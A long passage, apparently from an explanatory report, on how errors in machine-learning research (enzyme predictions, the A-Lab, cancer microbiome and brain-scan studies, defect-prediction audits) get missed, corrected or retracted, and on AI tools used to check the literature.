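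Even with the right files, an AI reviewer can accept a number that belongs to a different experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 the numbers they had traced by hand, each with the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's files. It recognised 95% of the properly supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. The team had also written a simpler program that confirms a number only if the words around it match the labels in the files. That program accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers but failed to confirm about half of the supported ones. Among the numbers that the team had not used to adjust either method, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were properly supported.

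## Errors missed by subject experts and by machine-learning experts

Reviewers in medicine or political science may approve faulty models because they don't know enough about machine learning. This is plausible for leakage, which someone who builds classifiers is more likely to suspect than someone who studies wars. In other papers, the machine learning looks sound, and only someone who knows the subject can see that the results are wrong. Computer scientists have also made plenty of errors even in fields where they review one another's work.

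### Functions for 464 proteins

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Biologists classify them with a four-part code, the Enzyme Commission (EC) number, in which each part describes the reaction more narrowly than the one before. About a quarter of the proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* still have no precise known function, although it is one of the most studied organisms.

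In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023), Kim, Kim and colleagues used a deep network to predict what enzymes do. They took 22 million enzyme sequences from the protein database UniProt and randomly set aside a tenth as a test set. On about two million test enzymes, 97% of the function codes the network assigned matched the database. They then gave it 1,569 *E. coli* proteins of uncertain function, and it assigned full or partial codes to 464. They picked three of these at random from a shortlist, made the proteins, and found that each carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube.

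Thomas (2025) points out in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that the work by Kim and colleagues looks careful to a reader who knows machine learning but not enzymes. The network had a well-regarded design, the data split was standard, and they had checked that the network focused on parts of each protein that matter for its function.

By chance, the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of the three tested proteins, YciO, more than a decade earlier. The model had predicted that YciO has the same function as TsaC, an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to survive. Her experiments had shown that the bacteria need TsaC even when they make extra YciO, so YciO cannot have the same function in the cell.

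The laboratory test had seemed to confirm the prediction because Kim and colleagues compared YciO's activity with a published figure for the equivalent enzyme in another bacterium, and YciO's was 6 to 13 times higher. But it was about 20,000 times lower than the activity of *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions. The genes for YciO and TsaC probably arose when one ancestral gene was duplicated. YciO has kept most of the ancestor's active site, where the reaction takes place, and may have kept a trace of its activity too. This shared ancestry also explains why looking inside the network gave false reassurance. The network had focused on a pattern typical of TsaC-like enzymes, which YciO also contains.

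de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, then checked 453 of the predictions one by one against databases and published experiments.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the UniProt entry | 27 |
| Correct and not in UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
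| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Implausible repeats of the same function | 126 |

By this count, 37% of the predictions were right and 54% were wrong. Of the 136 that were already in UniProt, 121 had exactly the same code there, and 87% of those codes were in the version of the database that Kim and colleagues had used to build their training data. The model may have been reproducing answers it had learned.

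Some of the errors are obvious to a specialist. The model predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce. It predicted that another, YrhB, carries out a reaction that the enzyme QueD is known to perform. Bacteria without QueD lose that activity completely, so YrhB can't be performing it as well.

The repeats took more work to judge, because many proteins in a cell can share a general function. *E. coli* has 29 known histidine kinases. The model labelled 12 more proteins as histidine kinases, but none of them resembles that family, and experiments had already shown that eight do something else. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the model assigns common labels when it can't distinguish between functions. They also found that correct predictions tended to depend strongly on a few positions in the protein, while no position had much influence on the wrong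 ones, a difference that may help flag errors.

The 97% score didn't reveal these errors because the test set contained only enzymes with known codes. Some of the unknown proteins are not enzymes, such as one that regulates genes, and a test on enzymes alone can't measure how often a model assigns an enzyme's function to something else. The model also chooses from a fixed list of codes, so it can't correctly label a protein whose function nobody has described yet. According to *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile*, a recent assessment of similar tools, no known method can identify new kinds of function.

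Of their 464 predictions, Kim and colleagues presented only 295, all complete codes, as unique to their new system. But their abstract describes the 464 genes as "un-annotated", and KAIST, the South Korean university where most of them worked, announced that AI had been used to "discover 464 enzymes". They do not appear to have published a reply to the critique, and the journal does not appear to have corrected the paper. Two of the researchers also co-wrote a 2025 review, *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence*, which credits deep learning models with "unprecedented accuracy and scalability", though they may have written it before they saw the critique.

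### New to the platform

Two weeks after the enzyme paper, *Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). It reported that the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California, had attempted 58 target compounds in 17 days and made 41 new materials. Machine-learning models proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other models then identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scattered by a crystal form a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged.

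*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a critique by chemists at Princeton and University College London, concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials. It was posted in January 2024 and published that March.

They objected that the predictions ignored disorder. The database that supplied the targets describes perfectly ordered crystals, in which every atom has a fixed place. In real crystals, two metals often share the same set of places at random. If chemists have already made the disordered version of a predicted compound, a laboratory that makes that version again has discovered nothing, and nobody has yet made the ordered compound that the computer predicted.

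Szymanski and colleagues tried to exclude known materials by choosing only compounds that the database marked as theoretical, then removing any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. But a database of ordered structures can list a compound as theoretical even though its disordered version is well known. A chemist who knew which metals tend to mix would have had reason to look further.

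In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, about two years after the critique, Szymanski and colleagues write that readers could misinterpret their original claims, and that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes among 57 targets. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and judged the other four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis.

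The paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the corrected text acknowledges earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. However, the copy on PubMed Central, a public archive of scientific papers, still has a summary line saying that the laboratory "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds". Few readers would have taken "novel" to mean new to the platform.

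The correction does not refute the chemists' criticism. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. By that rule, the A-Lab may have made 36 of its targets, even if most were already known, but by the chemists' rule it misidentified the disordered ones. The corrected paper is still evidence that a robot laboratory can make a good share of the compounds it is given, but no longer evidence that the A-Lab discovered dozens of new ones.

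Most of the enzyme researchers worked in biomolecular engineering or bioengineering, and the A-Lab was a materials science project, so neither team was made up of computer scientists working in an unfamiliar science. Both teams lacked narrower knowledge, such as the history of one protein or how certain metals behave. A machine-learning specialist among the enzyme paper's reviewers might have caught the overlap with the training data, but probably not the mycothiol error.

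### Predicting software bugs

Software engineers use machine learning to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. The researchers and reviewers in this field are mostly computer scientists, so unfamiliarity with computing can't explain their errors. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 1,585 such experiments appeared between 2019 and 2023. It checked 101 of them, almost all chosen at random, for nine problems.

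| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
| A misleading measure of success | 68 |
| No indication of how much the results vary | 59 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
| No measure that shows whether the model beats guessing | 43 |
| Too little detail to reproduce the study | 42 |
| No clear link to the data | 34 |
| No clear test on unseen data | 31 |
| Many significance tests without a correction | 18 |

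Only one paper had none of these problems, and the median paper had four. Of the 427 problems, 219 concerned the design or analysis. Others, such as a paywall or a missing link, do not make a result wrong. The auditors found no test on held-out data in 24 papers, and couldn't tell whether there was one in another seven. Lacking such a test is the most basic fault on Kapoor and Narayanan's list of leaks.

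The misleading measures include accuracy, which 38 papers used even though bugs are usually rare, and F1, which 61 used. F1 combines precision *P*, another name for positive predictive value, with recall *R*, another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A rule that flags every component as buggy has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of components that have bugs. The rule's F1 is 0.33 if that share is 20% and 0.67 if it is 50%. A model with an F1 of 0.6 is therefore much better than this useless rule on the first dataset but worse on the second. Destefanis and colleagues cite an earlier review of 33 studies, 16 of which contained at least one result worse than guessing.

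Forty-six papers used significance tests, with a median of 24 tests per paper and a maximum of 704. If 24 independent tests compare methods that are equally good, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% threshold is about 71%. Statisticians have standard corrections for this, but 18 of the 46 papers didn't use one.

The auditors saw no improvement over the five years, and papers with more citations were not noticeably better. Two papers that other researchers had cited contained garbled phrases such as "novel insects" for "new bugs", which suggests that someone had disguised copied text by translating it into another language and back.

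The audit is only a partial test of machine-learning specialists. Many people who predict software bugs apply learning methods without developing them, much as doctors do. Some of the nine problems are matters of judgement, and the popularity of F1 suggests that many researchers don't consider it misleading. The audit covered no other field, so it can't show whether computer scientists make fewer errors than researchers in other fields.

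### A conference track for refutations

People who develop learning methods publish mainly at large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these conferences should have a separate track for refutations and critiques. They list disputed papers that specialists had not only accepted but often singled out for praise:

- A paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects people's privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that it protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the conclusion.
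- Another award winner, from ICML 2023, presented a way to train models without tuning the size of each training step. Francesco Orabona objected that its main idea was eight years old and that stronger results already existed.
- A *Nature* paper and two highlighted NeurIPS papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their position developed activity patterns like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and others found that the patterns did not arise from the task and that the researchers had built them in through subtle design choices.
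- An influential OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far one way of selecting a language model's answers shifts them from its usual output. The formula was supposed to be exact but gives only an upper limit. Other studies had relied on it, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to check how the error affected them.
- Several papers, including one in *Nature*, warned that AI models will deteriorate quickly as they train on the output of earlier models. Critics showed that this depends on discarding all the older data each time. When they kept real data in the mix, there was little or no deterioration.

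They also cite a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. It re-examined more than 16 prominent publications, some as much as six years old, and found that many of the claimed improvements were not real. In another case, a new training method seemed better than a standard one because nobody had tuned the standard one properly. Similarly weak comparisons misled readers about fluids and earthquakes, but here the reviewers were specialists in the methods.

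The list cannot show how common such failures are, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose the cases themselves. Some of these researchers were also directly involved in three of the five disputes above, those over the tuning method, brain-like patterns and deteriorating models. They acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and that many of these probably have two sides. The dispute over deteriorating models is about which assumption is realistic, not a mistake in the experiments. Still, the awards and highlights make it hard to argue that these papers got through because no specialist was paying attention.

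Conference reviewers miss errors partly because they have only a few weeks to review papers. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, far more than qualified reviewers can handle. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that reforming ordinary review can fix this, so they propose a new conference track to reward people who find errors later. Its reviewers would ask whether a critique was correct, constructive and about something important. The researchers under criticism could respond during the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper.

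One objection to a separate track for critiques is that the main conference programmes already accept good ones. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that reviewers often don't care about the paper being criticised, or have ties to it. Another objection is that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions. Critics can also be wrong. In one example from the proposal, a team reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

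### Is machine learning to blame?

In February 2019, the statistician Genevera Allen gave a talk about studies that had used machine learning to divide patients into subtypes of a disease. The subtypes could not be reproduced, which the researchers could have discovered by rerunning the analysis on slightly changed data. News reports said that machine learning was causing a crisis in science. Argamon (2019) replied in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning* that the problem was poor reasoning and missing controls.

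Argamon compares these studies with research from the 1930s that seemed to show that preschool raised children's IQ, especially for those who started with low scores. Critics pointed out in 1940 that regression to the mean and other statistical effects could explain the results, but nobody concluded that statistics was causing a crisis in science. Regression to the mean means that children who do unusually badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, whether or not they go to preschool.

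Much of the evidence from computer science supports this view. Statisticians warned about untested models and uncorrected significance tests long before deep learning, and comparing a method with a badly tuned rival is unfair in any science. The main dispute about the A-Lab was over what counts as a new material, so it could also have arisen if people had mixed the powders by hand.

Old examples of bad statistics show that scientists can make these errors without machine learning, but not that machine learning leaves the number of errors unchanged. Destefanis and colleagues suggest that researchers' freedom in designing experiments may make mistakes easier. A typical paper in their audit compared five methods on ten datasets with three measures, which gives 150 results to choose from. An error can also inflate the measured performance of a flexible model more than that of a simple one, as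 it did for the random forest in the civil war research.

The enzyme paper made too many claims to check easily. One system produced 464 claims about biology at once, its developers tested three, and specialists then had to check hundreds by hand. Reputation may have added to the problem. Thomas reports that the original paper had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention, while the preprint of the critique got a small fraction of that attention. Some of this gap is normal, because a new method usually interests more people than a list of its errors, so the gap is weak evidence that people trusted the paper because it used deep learning.

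A third explanation is that errors are missed because subject experts and machine-learning experts each assume the other group has checked for them. Thomas admits to being no expert on *E. coli* enzymes, and points out that for most deep learning papers no subject expert has checked the output in detail. The autism photographs also fit this explanation. Many of the papers that used them appeared in computer science venues. Tim Kersjes of Springer Nature thinks awareness of ethics and privacy there may differ from that in psychiatry or paediatrics, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*.

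The enzyme paper is the best example of such a gap. It passed the usual machine-learning checks, and its laboratory tests showed real chemical activity, but nobody had compared all the predictions with what microbiologists already knew. The A-Lab's gap was within materials science, between people who calculate which crystals should exist and people who make them. A gap between fields cannot explain the missed errors in the software papers or the award-winning conference papers, where the reviewers worked in the same field as the researchers. It also cannot explain why medical reviewers missed most of the errors planted in ordinary medical papers.

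These explanations can all be true of the same paper, and the cases cannot show how much each contributes overall. To find out whether machine learning makes errors more common, someone would have to compare papers on the same question, some using older methods and some using newer ones, and check both groups equally closely.

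## How published errors are corrected or persist

Once reviewers have approved a faulty paper, it usually stays uncorrected until someone outside the original team redoes the analysis and persuades the journal to act. The journal can publish a correction, attach an expression of concern while it investigates, or retract the paper. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice that its findings are unreliable. One paper on cancer was retracted more than four years after publication, and one on suicide after more than five.

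### Bacteria that were mostly human

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, published in *Nature* on 11 March 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues searched 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of tumour data, for bacterial and viral DNA and RNA. They reported that 32 of 33 types of cancer each had a distinct mixture of microbes. Most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate, and some worked from blood samples, which raised hopes of a single blood test for many cancers.

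*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes two separate faults. The researchers had become suspicious because many of the models relied on organisms that nobody had found in people, including some that live in the sea or on plants.

The first fault was in how Poore and colleagues counted microbes. A sequencing machine reads genetic material in short fragments, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour come from the patient. Poore and colleagues discarded the reads that earlier software had matched to the human genome, then compared the rest with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. But this step missed many human reads. An average of 1.4 to 3.3 million per sample remained in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. Many of the microbial genomes were also unfinished drafts that contained short stretches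 of human DNA labelled as bacterial. Since the database did not include the human genome, a leftover human read could match one of these stretches and be counted as bacterial.

Gihawi and colleagues recounted 156 bladder cancer samples with a database that included the human genome and only finished bacterial genomes.

| Type of bacteria | Reads per sample, published | Reads per sample, recounted |
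|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, researchers extracted from one tumour the reads that matched *Streptococcus* in a database without the human genome. Of these reads, 98.1% were human.

The second fault explains the classifier's nearly perfect scores better than these false counts do. Every tumour contains human DNA, so the false counts would not necessarily produce such high scores. Laboratories process samples differently, so Poore and colleagues had adjusted, or normalised, the counts to remove these differences. The adjustment gave samples of the same cancer similar values, even where the original counts contained no information.

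The clearest example is *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from it, and that sample had two. All 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, had none. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, while only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A rule that flags values at or below this number therefore finds 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flags about 0.4% of the other samples. In one version of the data, the shrimp virus was the most important feature in the model for this cancer.

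Suppose a program corrects every value for the laboratory that processed the sample, and one laboratory processed nearly all the samples of one cancer. Even if every count is zero, the correction can give that laboratory's samples a distinct value, which then identifies the cancer. Holding back a test set does not help if the program has already adjusted all the samples together, because the test samples contain the same distinct value. AI Snake Oil classed the error as leakage.

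### The defence and the retraction

Gihawi and colleagues posted their critique online on 31 July 2023, and the journal *mBio* published it on 9 October. Knight told The New York Times (2023) that his team had used the best resources it could in 2020 and had since improved its methods for a paper in *Cell*. In February 2024 the team published a longer defence, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, reporting that new analyses with updated methods still found microbial signatures specific to each cancer, and that another group had confirmed this in separate patients.

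If those analyses are right, they support the general idea that cancers differ in their microbes, but they do not make the 2020 counts correct or show that a model could reach 95% to 100% accuracy without the artificial marks. *Nature* asked experts to review the critique and the reply, and retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) quotes the notice as saying the conclusions were "no longer supported". Knight later said the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

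Later research has narrowed the claim. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the recount to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer, and the results reinforced the critique. Several of these researchers had also worked on the critique, so the recount was not independent. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, a 2026 study, found that many widely reported links between bacteria and tumours were probably false, but it also identified one bacterium that made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory. Some microbes may well matter in some cancers, but this is a much weaker claim than that almost every cancer has a distinctive microbial signature.

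By the time of the retraction, other publications had cited the paper 610 times, and it had been central to the founding of the company Micronoma. Gihawi and colleagues judged more than a dozen follow-up studies likely to be invalid. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the data in a 2022 study that predicted patients' prognosis and response to drugs. In *Retraction Note*, they explain that they reran the study with an updated method, could not reproduce their results, and so retracted it. Other work is still in dispute. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* points out that a later study by Knight's group used some of the same data processing, although the group argues that it has dealt with the criticisms.

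### Suicidal thoughts in 34 brain scans

In October 2017 Marcel Just, David Brent and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a classifier could identify people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Seventeen people with such thoughts and 17 without them lay in a scanner while thinking about words, some connected with death or suicide and others positive or negative. The classifier put 31 of the 34 in the right group, an accuracy of 91%.

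Even with a clean test, 34 people would leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for 31 correct answers out of 34 runs from about 76% to 98%.

The test was flawed, however. The classifier used only the six words and five places in the brain that best separated the two groups. Timothy Verstynen, a neuroscientist at the same university as Just, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania objected that the team had chosen these features using data from the same people it then tested the classifier on. The same type of leak made brain scans seem to predict attention problems.

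A result that looks impossible by chance can become unsurprising when researchers pick the features using the same people they test the classifier on. A classifier that guesses at random has about a one in 2.6 million chance of getting at least 31 of 34 people (91%) right. But there are 593,775 ways to choose six words from 30, and if each choice gave an independent set of guesses, the chance that at least one would score that well would be about 20%. Also choosing five places in the brain from ten would multiply the number of combinations by 252, and around 57 of them would then be expected to reach that score by luck. Real combinations overlap a great deal, and no team would try them all, so these numbers do not estimate how much luck contributed to the published score.

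Just and colleagues rechecked their analysis while preparing a reply and confirmed that the method was flawed. They retracted the paper in April 2023, almost five and a half years after it was published. Whether brain scans can reveal suicidal thoughts is still an open question, and answering it would require more participants and a test on data not used to build the model.

### Who pays for a correction

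A critic first needs the data, and preferably the code. Gihawi and colleagues could download both the original sequencing data and the table of counts that Poore and colleagues had made from them. Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the critique, told Retraction Watch that his group found the main errors "almost right away". The group also had unusual expertise, because one of its laboratories had developed the program that Poore and colleagues used to identify microbes. When a paper doesn't link to its code, as most of the papers on predicting software bugs don't, a critic has to ask the authors, who would have to spend time preparing files that might lead to their paper being retracted.

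The critic does most of the work of reproducing an analysis. The cancer critique had nine authors, who recounted the microbes in more than 700 samples. The people who benefit most from such a check are researchers who would have built on the result, investors in a test that might not work, and patients who would have taken it, but each of them can wait for somebody else to do it. The critic may get a publication, but usually a less prominent one than the original, which is why some machine-learning researchers want a conference track for refutations.

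The critic must also persuade a journal to act. In 2016 David Allison and colleagues described in *Nature* their attempts to get errors in published papers corrected. One journal took 11 months to approve a retraction, and in another case they were still waiting for a substantive response from the paper's authors after 15 months. Policies varied so much that they sometimes did not know whether to write to the author or the publisher, and they could be charged a fee to publish an expression of concern about someone else's paper.

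Corrections are also hard for editors. STAT's *Why are journals so slow at corrections and retractions?* (2023) reports that many editors are overwhelmed by allegations and lack the resources to handle them, and that a culture of fear surrounds corrections. Retracting a paper may anger its authors and means admitting that the journal's review failed, while delay seldom has consequences for the editor. A journal can also publish the criticism without changing the paper, as *Nature* did in the aftershock dispute.

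The main harm to authors from a retraction is to their reputation, because many people take it as a sign of misconduct, so even honest authors have a reason to resist. Just and colleagues accepted the criticism after rechecking their work, and Hermida and colleagues retracted a paper that relied on someone else's faulty data. Treating such retractions like fraud would punish the behaviour that correction depends on.

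### After the notice

A retraction also has to reach the people who already believe the result, and nobody is specifically responsible for telling them. In a 2021 study of biomedical papers, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) contained any sign that the citing authors knew about the retraction. Some authors may have worked from a copy saved before the retraction, and a paper can mention a retracted study in passing without relying on it, but the other 12,530 passages still give readers no warning.

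According to the University of Michigan's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough* (2022), news outlets and social media often circulate flawed papers widely, but attention has typically faded before the retraction. Reporters then have little reason to return to the subject. The same research found that papers later retracted had often attracted more critical comments on Twitter beforehand, so editors who watched for such comments might have found some problems earlier.

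### A deadline of 25 weeks

Retractions come about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch database figures cited in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026). LaLIST's *Les articles de recherche erronés devraient être rétractés plus rapidement* (2026), a French summary of an article in *Science*, gives an average of three years, also counted from publication. Journals do not usually disclose when they learned of a problem, so nobody knows how long they take to retract a paper after that.

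In November 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report called *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*. According to LaLIST's summary, it recommends that journals assess a complaint within four weeks, put a notice on the article within 12 and finish the investigation within 25. 文, drawing on *Nature*'s coverage, describes the 12 weeks as the target for completing most reviews of a single paper and six months as the limit for nearly all. The existing guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which many journals follow, recommend only a prompt response.

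The report also recommends that journals look for errors themselves, for example by monitoring websites where readers discuss papers. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* says editors should judge whether a paper is reliable separately from any misconduct inquiry, because misconduct involves intent and blame. An editor could then retract a paper with an invalid test without waiting for a university to decide whether anyone cheated. Dorothy Bishop, who served on the committee and had earlier criticised the autism photographs, wants authors to be able to retract a paper without the stigma of misconduct.

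How much a deadline would help depends on when the delay occurs. The cancer paper went unretracted for three years and almost five months before the critique appeared online, and for another 47 weeks afterward. If *Nature* had learned of the problem on the day of the preprint and finished within 25 weeks, it would have retracted the paper about five months earlier. That would have cut the total time before retraction by only a tenth, because most of the delay came before anyone had publicly described the errors.

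In other cases the journal causes more of the delay. בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, gives the example of a 2021 study in *Scientific Reports* that argued that an exploding asteroid had destroyed an ancient city near the Dead Sea. The journal published an article about errors in the study's data analysis in 2022 but did not retract the study until April 2025.

The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus told *Nature* that the timetable was sensible and useful, but that some of the other recommendations repeated familiar principles that are hard to enforce, such as asking researchers to keep high standards. The timetable is also only advice. It may be most likely to work if journals adopt the proposal to publish how long they take, because authors, libraries and funders could then compare journals.

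The National Academies had planned to release the report on 19 November but halted the release because some references were wrong. בליזובסקי writes that *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) is milder, saying that the cited publications were real and supported the text but that some authors' first names were incorrect. Staff had added references after the report's peer review, and nobody had made a final check. The organisation then verified every citation and ran parts of the text through an AI-writing detector, which flagged nothing. Such detectors make mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about how the errors arose.

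The corrected report came out on 24 November, five days late. The error was easy to correct because anyone could look up the names, nobody disputed them, and the organisation that had made the mistake could fix it itself.

### The 872 errors in astrophysics

AI could make errors easier to find, which would help most with papers that nobody has yet had a reason to check. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. But somebody still has to check whether each supposed fault is real.

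In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that the audit had screened the 50,000 only for signs such as copied text, retractions and chatbot phrases, and had found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers, an average of 1.3 major errors per paper. Of those 659 papers, 200 were chosen because they were the most cited.

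Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the AI audit's claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how heavy elements build up in galaxies over time. The audit objected that the paper's simulations matched observations only if one mixed different ways of measuring those elements. Torrey thought the paper's description of the match was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence and not an error. The AI's proposed correction put too much weight on a single method of measurement. Astronomers generally avoid relying on one method because each is known to be uncertain. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that the audit listed as criticising the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

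Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors were the AI's own and that specialists could spot them quickly. Torrey checked only a few, chosen because he knew the papers, so nobody can calculate from his checks what share of the 872 is wrong. But the burden of proof lies with the audit, which published its total before specialists had checked the individual claims. At an hour per claim, one specialist would need about 22 working weeks to check them all. An audit like this makes accusations easy to produce and leaves the work of answering them to the people it accuses.

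### Audits that found real errors

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. Human experts examined 316 of them and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the results under the headline *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), which says that 99.2% of papers in top venues had problems. The article also reports that 54% of the flagged mistakes concerned mathematics or formulas. In 30.8% of NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of ICLR papers, the checker found a mistake that might affect how readers interpret the results. These last two percentages are a better guide to whether to believe the findings, because the 99.2% also counts mistakes such as misprinted symbols, which may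 change nothing.

In mathematics, someone who knows the subject can often settle a dispute about an error by checking one step of a proof. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a calculation in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper that the author had wondered about for some time. This result is encouraging, but five cases are too few to establish a rate, since a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in 20 attempts.

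Checking references is even more mechanical, because the cited paper either exists or does not. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one such reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The team first filtered out likely false alarms, then searched four databases for each remaining reference, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. An invented reference suggests that nobody checked the text carefully, though it does not prove that the paper's analysis is wrong.

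AI agents can also try to rerun the research. In July 2026 an American company had them try this with the 168 papers chosen for talks at the ICML conference. Ninety-two of the papers made at least five claims that the agents could test. 程 reports that the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and at least 80% in only eight.

A failed attempt to reproduce a result does not prove an error. Some papers' code lacked important files or depended on software that had since changed, and four papers relied on AI models that were no longer available. Other failures revealed contradictions. One paper promoted its method mainly for training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%, about eight times as many.

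### Finding errors without raising false alarms

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models find known kinds of error in studies of government policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol became the first model to find 99%, in papers that each contained a single error. The price of finding half the errors had fallen roughly ninetyfold in a year.

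The 99% is recall, the share of errors the checker finds, and does not measure how many of its warnings are false. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of warnings that are correct, separately, using an earlier model. Suppose 1,000 papers make 50 claims each, and one claim in every paper is wrong. A checker with 99% recall finds 990 of the 1,000 errors. If it also flags 2% of the 49,000 sound claims, it raises 980 false alarms. About half its warnings are then false because sound claims far outnumber errors, just as healthy people far outnumber sick ones in the test for a rare illness.

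Authors can deal with false alarms more easily than journals or outside critics can, because they know the work and nobody accuses them in public. They can also fix a real mistake before others rely on it. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Gehrunger had AI search for counterexamples to the claims in 793 mathematics papers posted online. It flagged major errors in 5.95% of the 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.46% of the 137 from August and September.

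The second percentage represents just two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If authors had checked their drafts with similar models, they would have removed the errors that such models can find, and the search would miss any others.

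## Checks that show whether a result deserves trust

Researchers can check a result by looking for mistakes in the paper or its code. They can also run the whole method on a task it should fail, or test the finished model on cases that nobody could have used to build it. These tests have exposed errors that reviewers missed, but each catches only certain faults.

### Shuffling the labels

A negative control is a test that should find nothing, like the recording of the watermelon. If it finds something, the method has a fault. The cheapest negative control for a classifier needs no new data. The researcher deals the labels out to the cases at random, repeats the whole analysis and records the score. After hundreds of repeats, these scores show what the method produces when the measurements have no real connection with the labels. The researcher then calculates

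p = (1 + number of shuffled runs scoring at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

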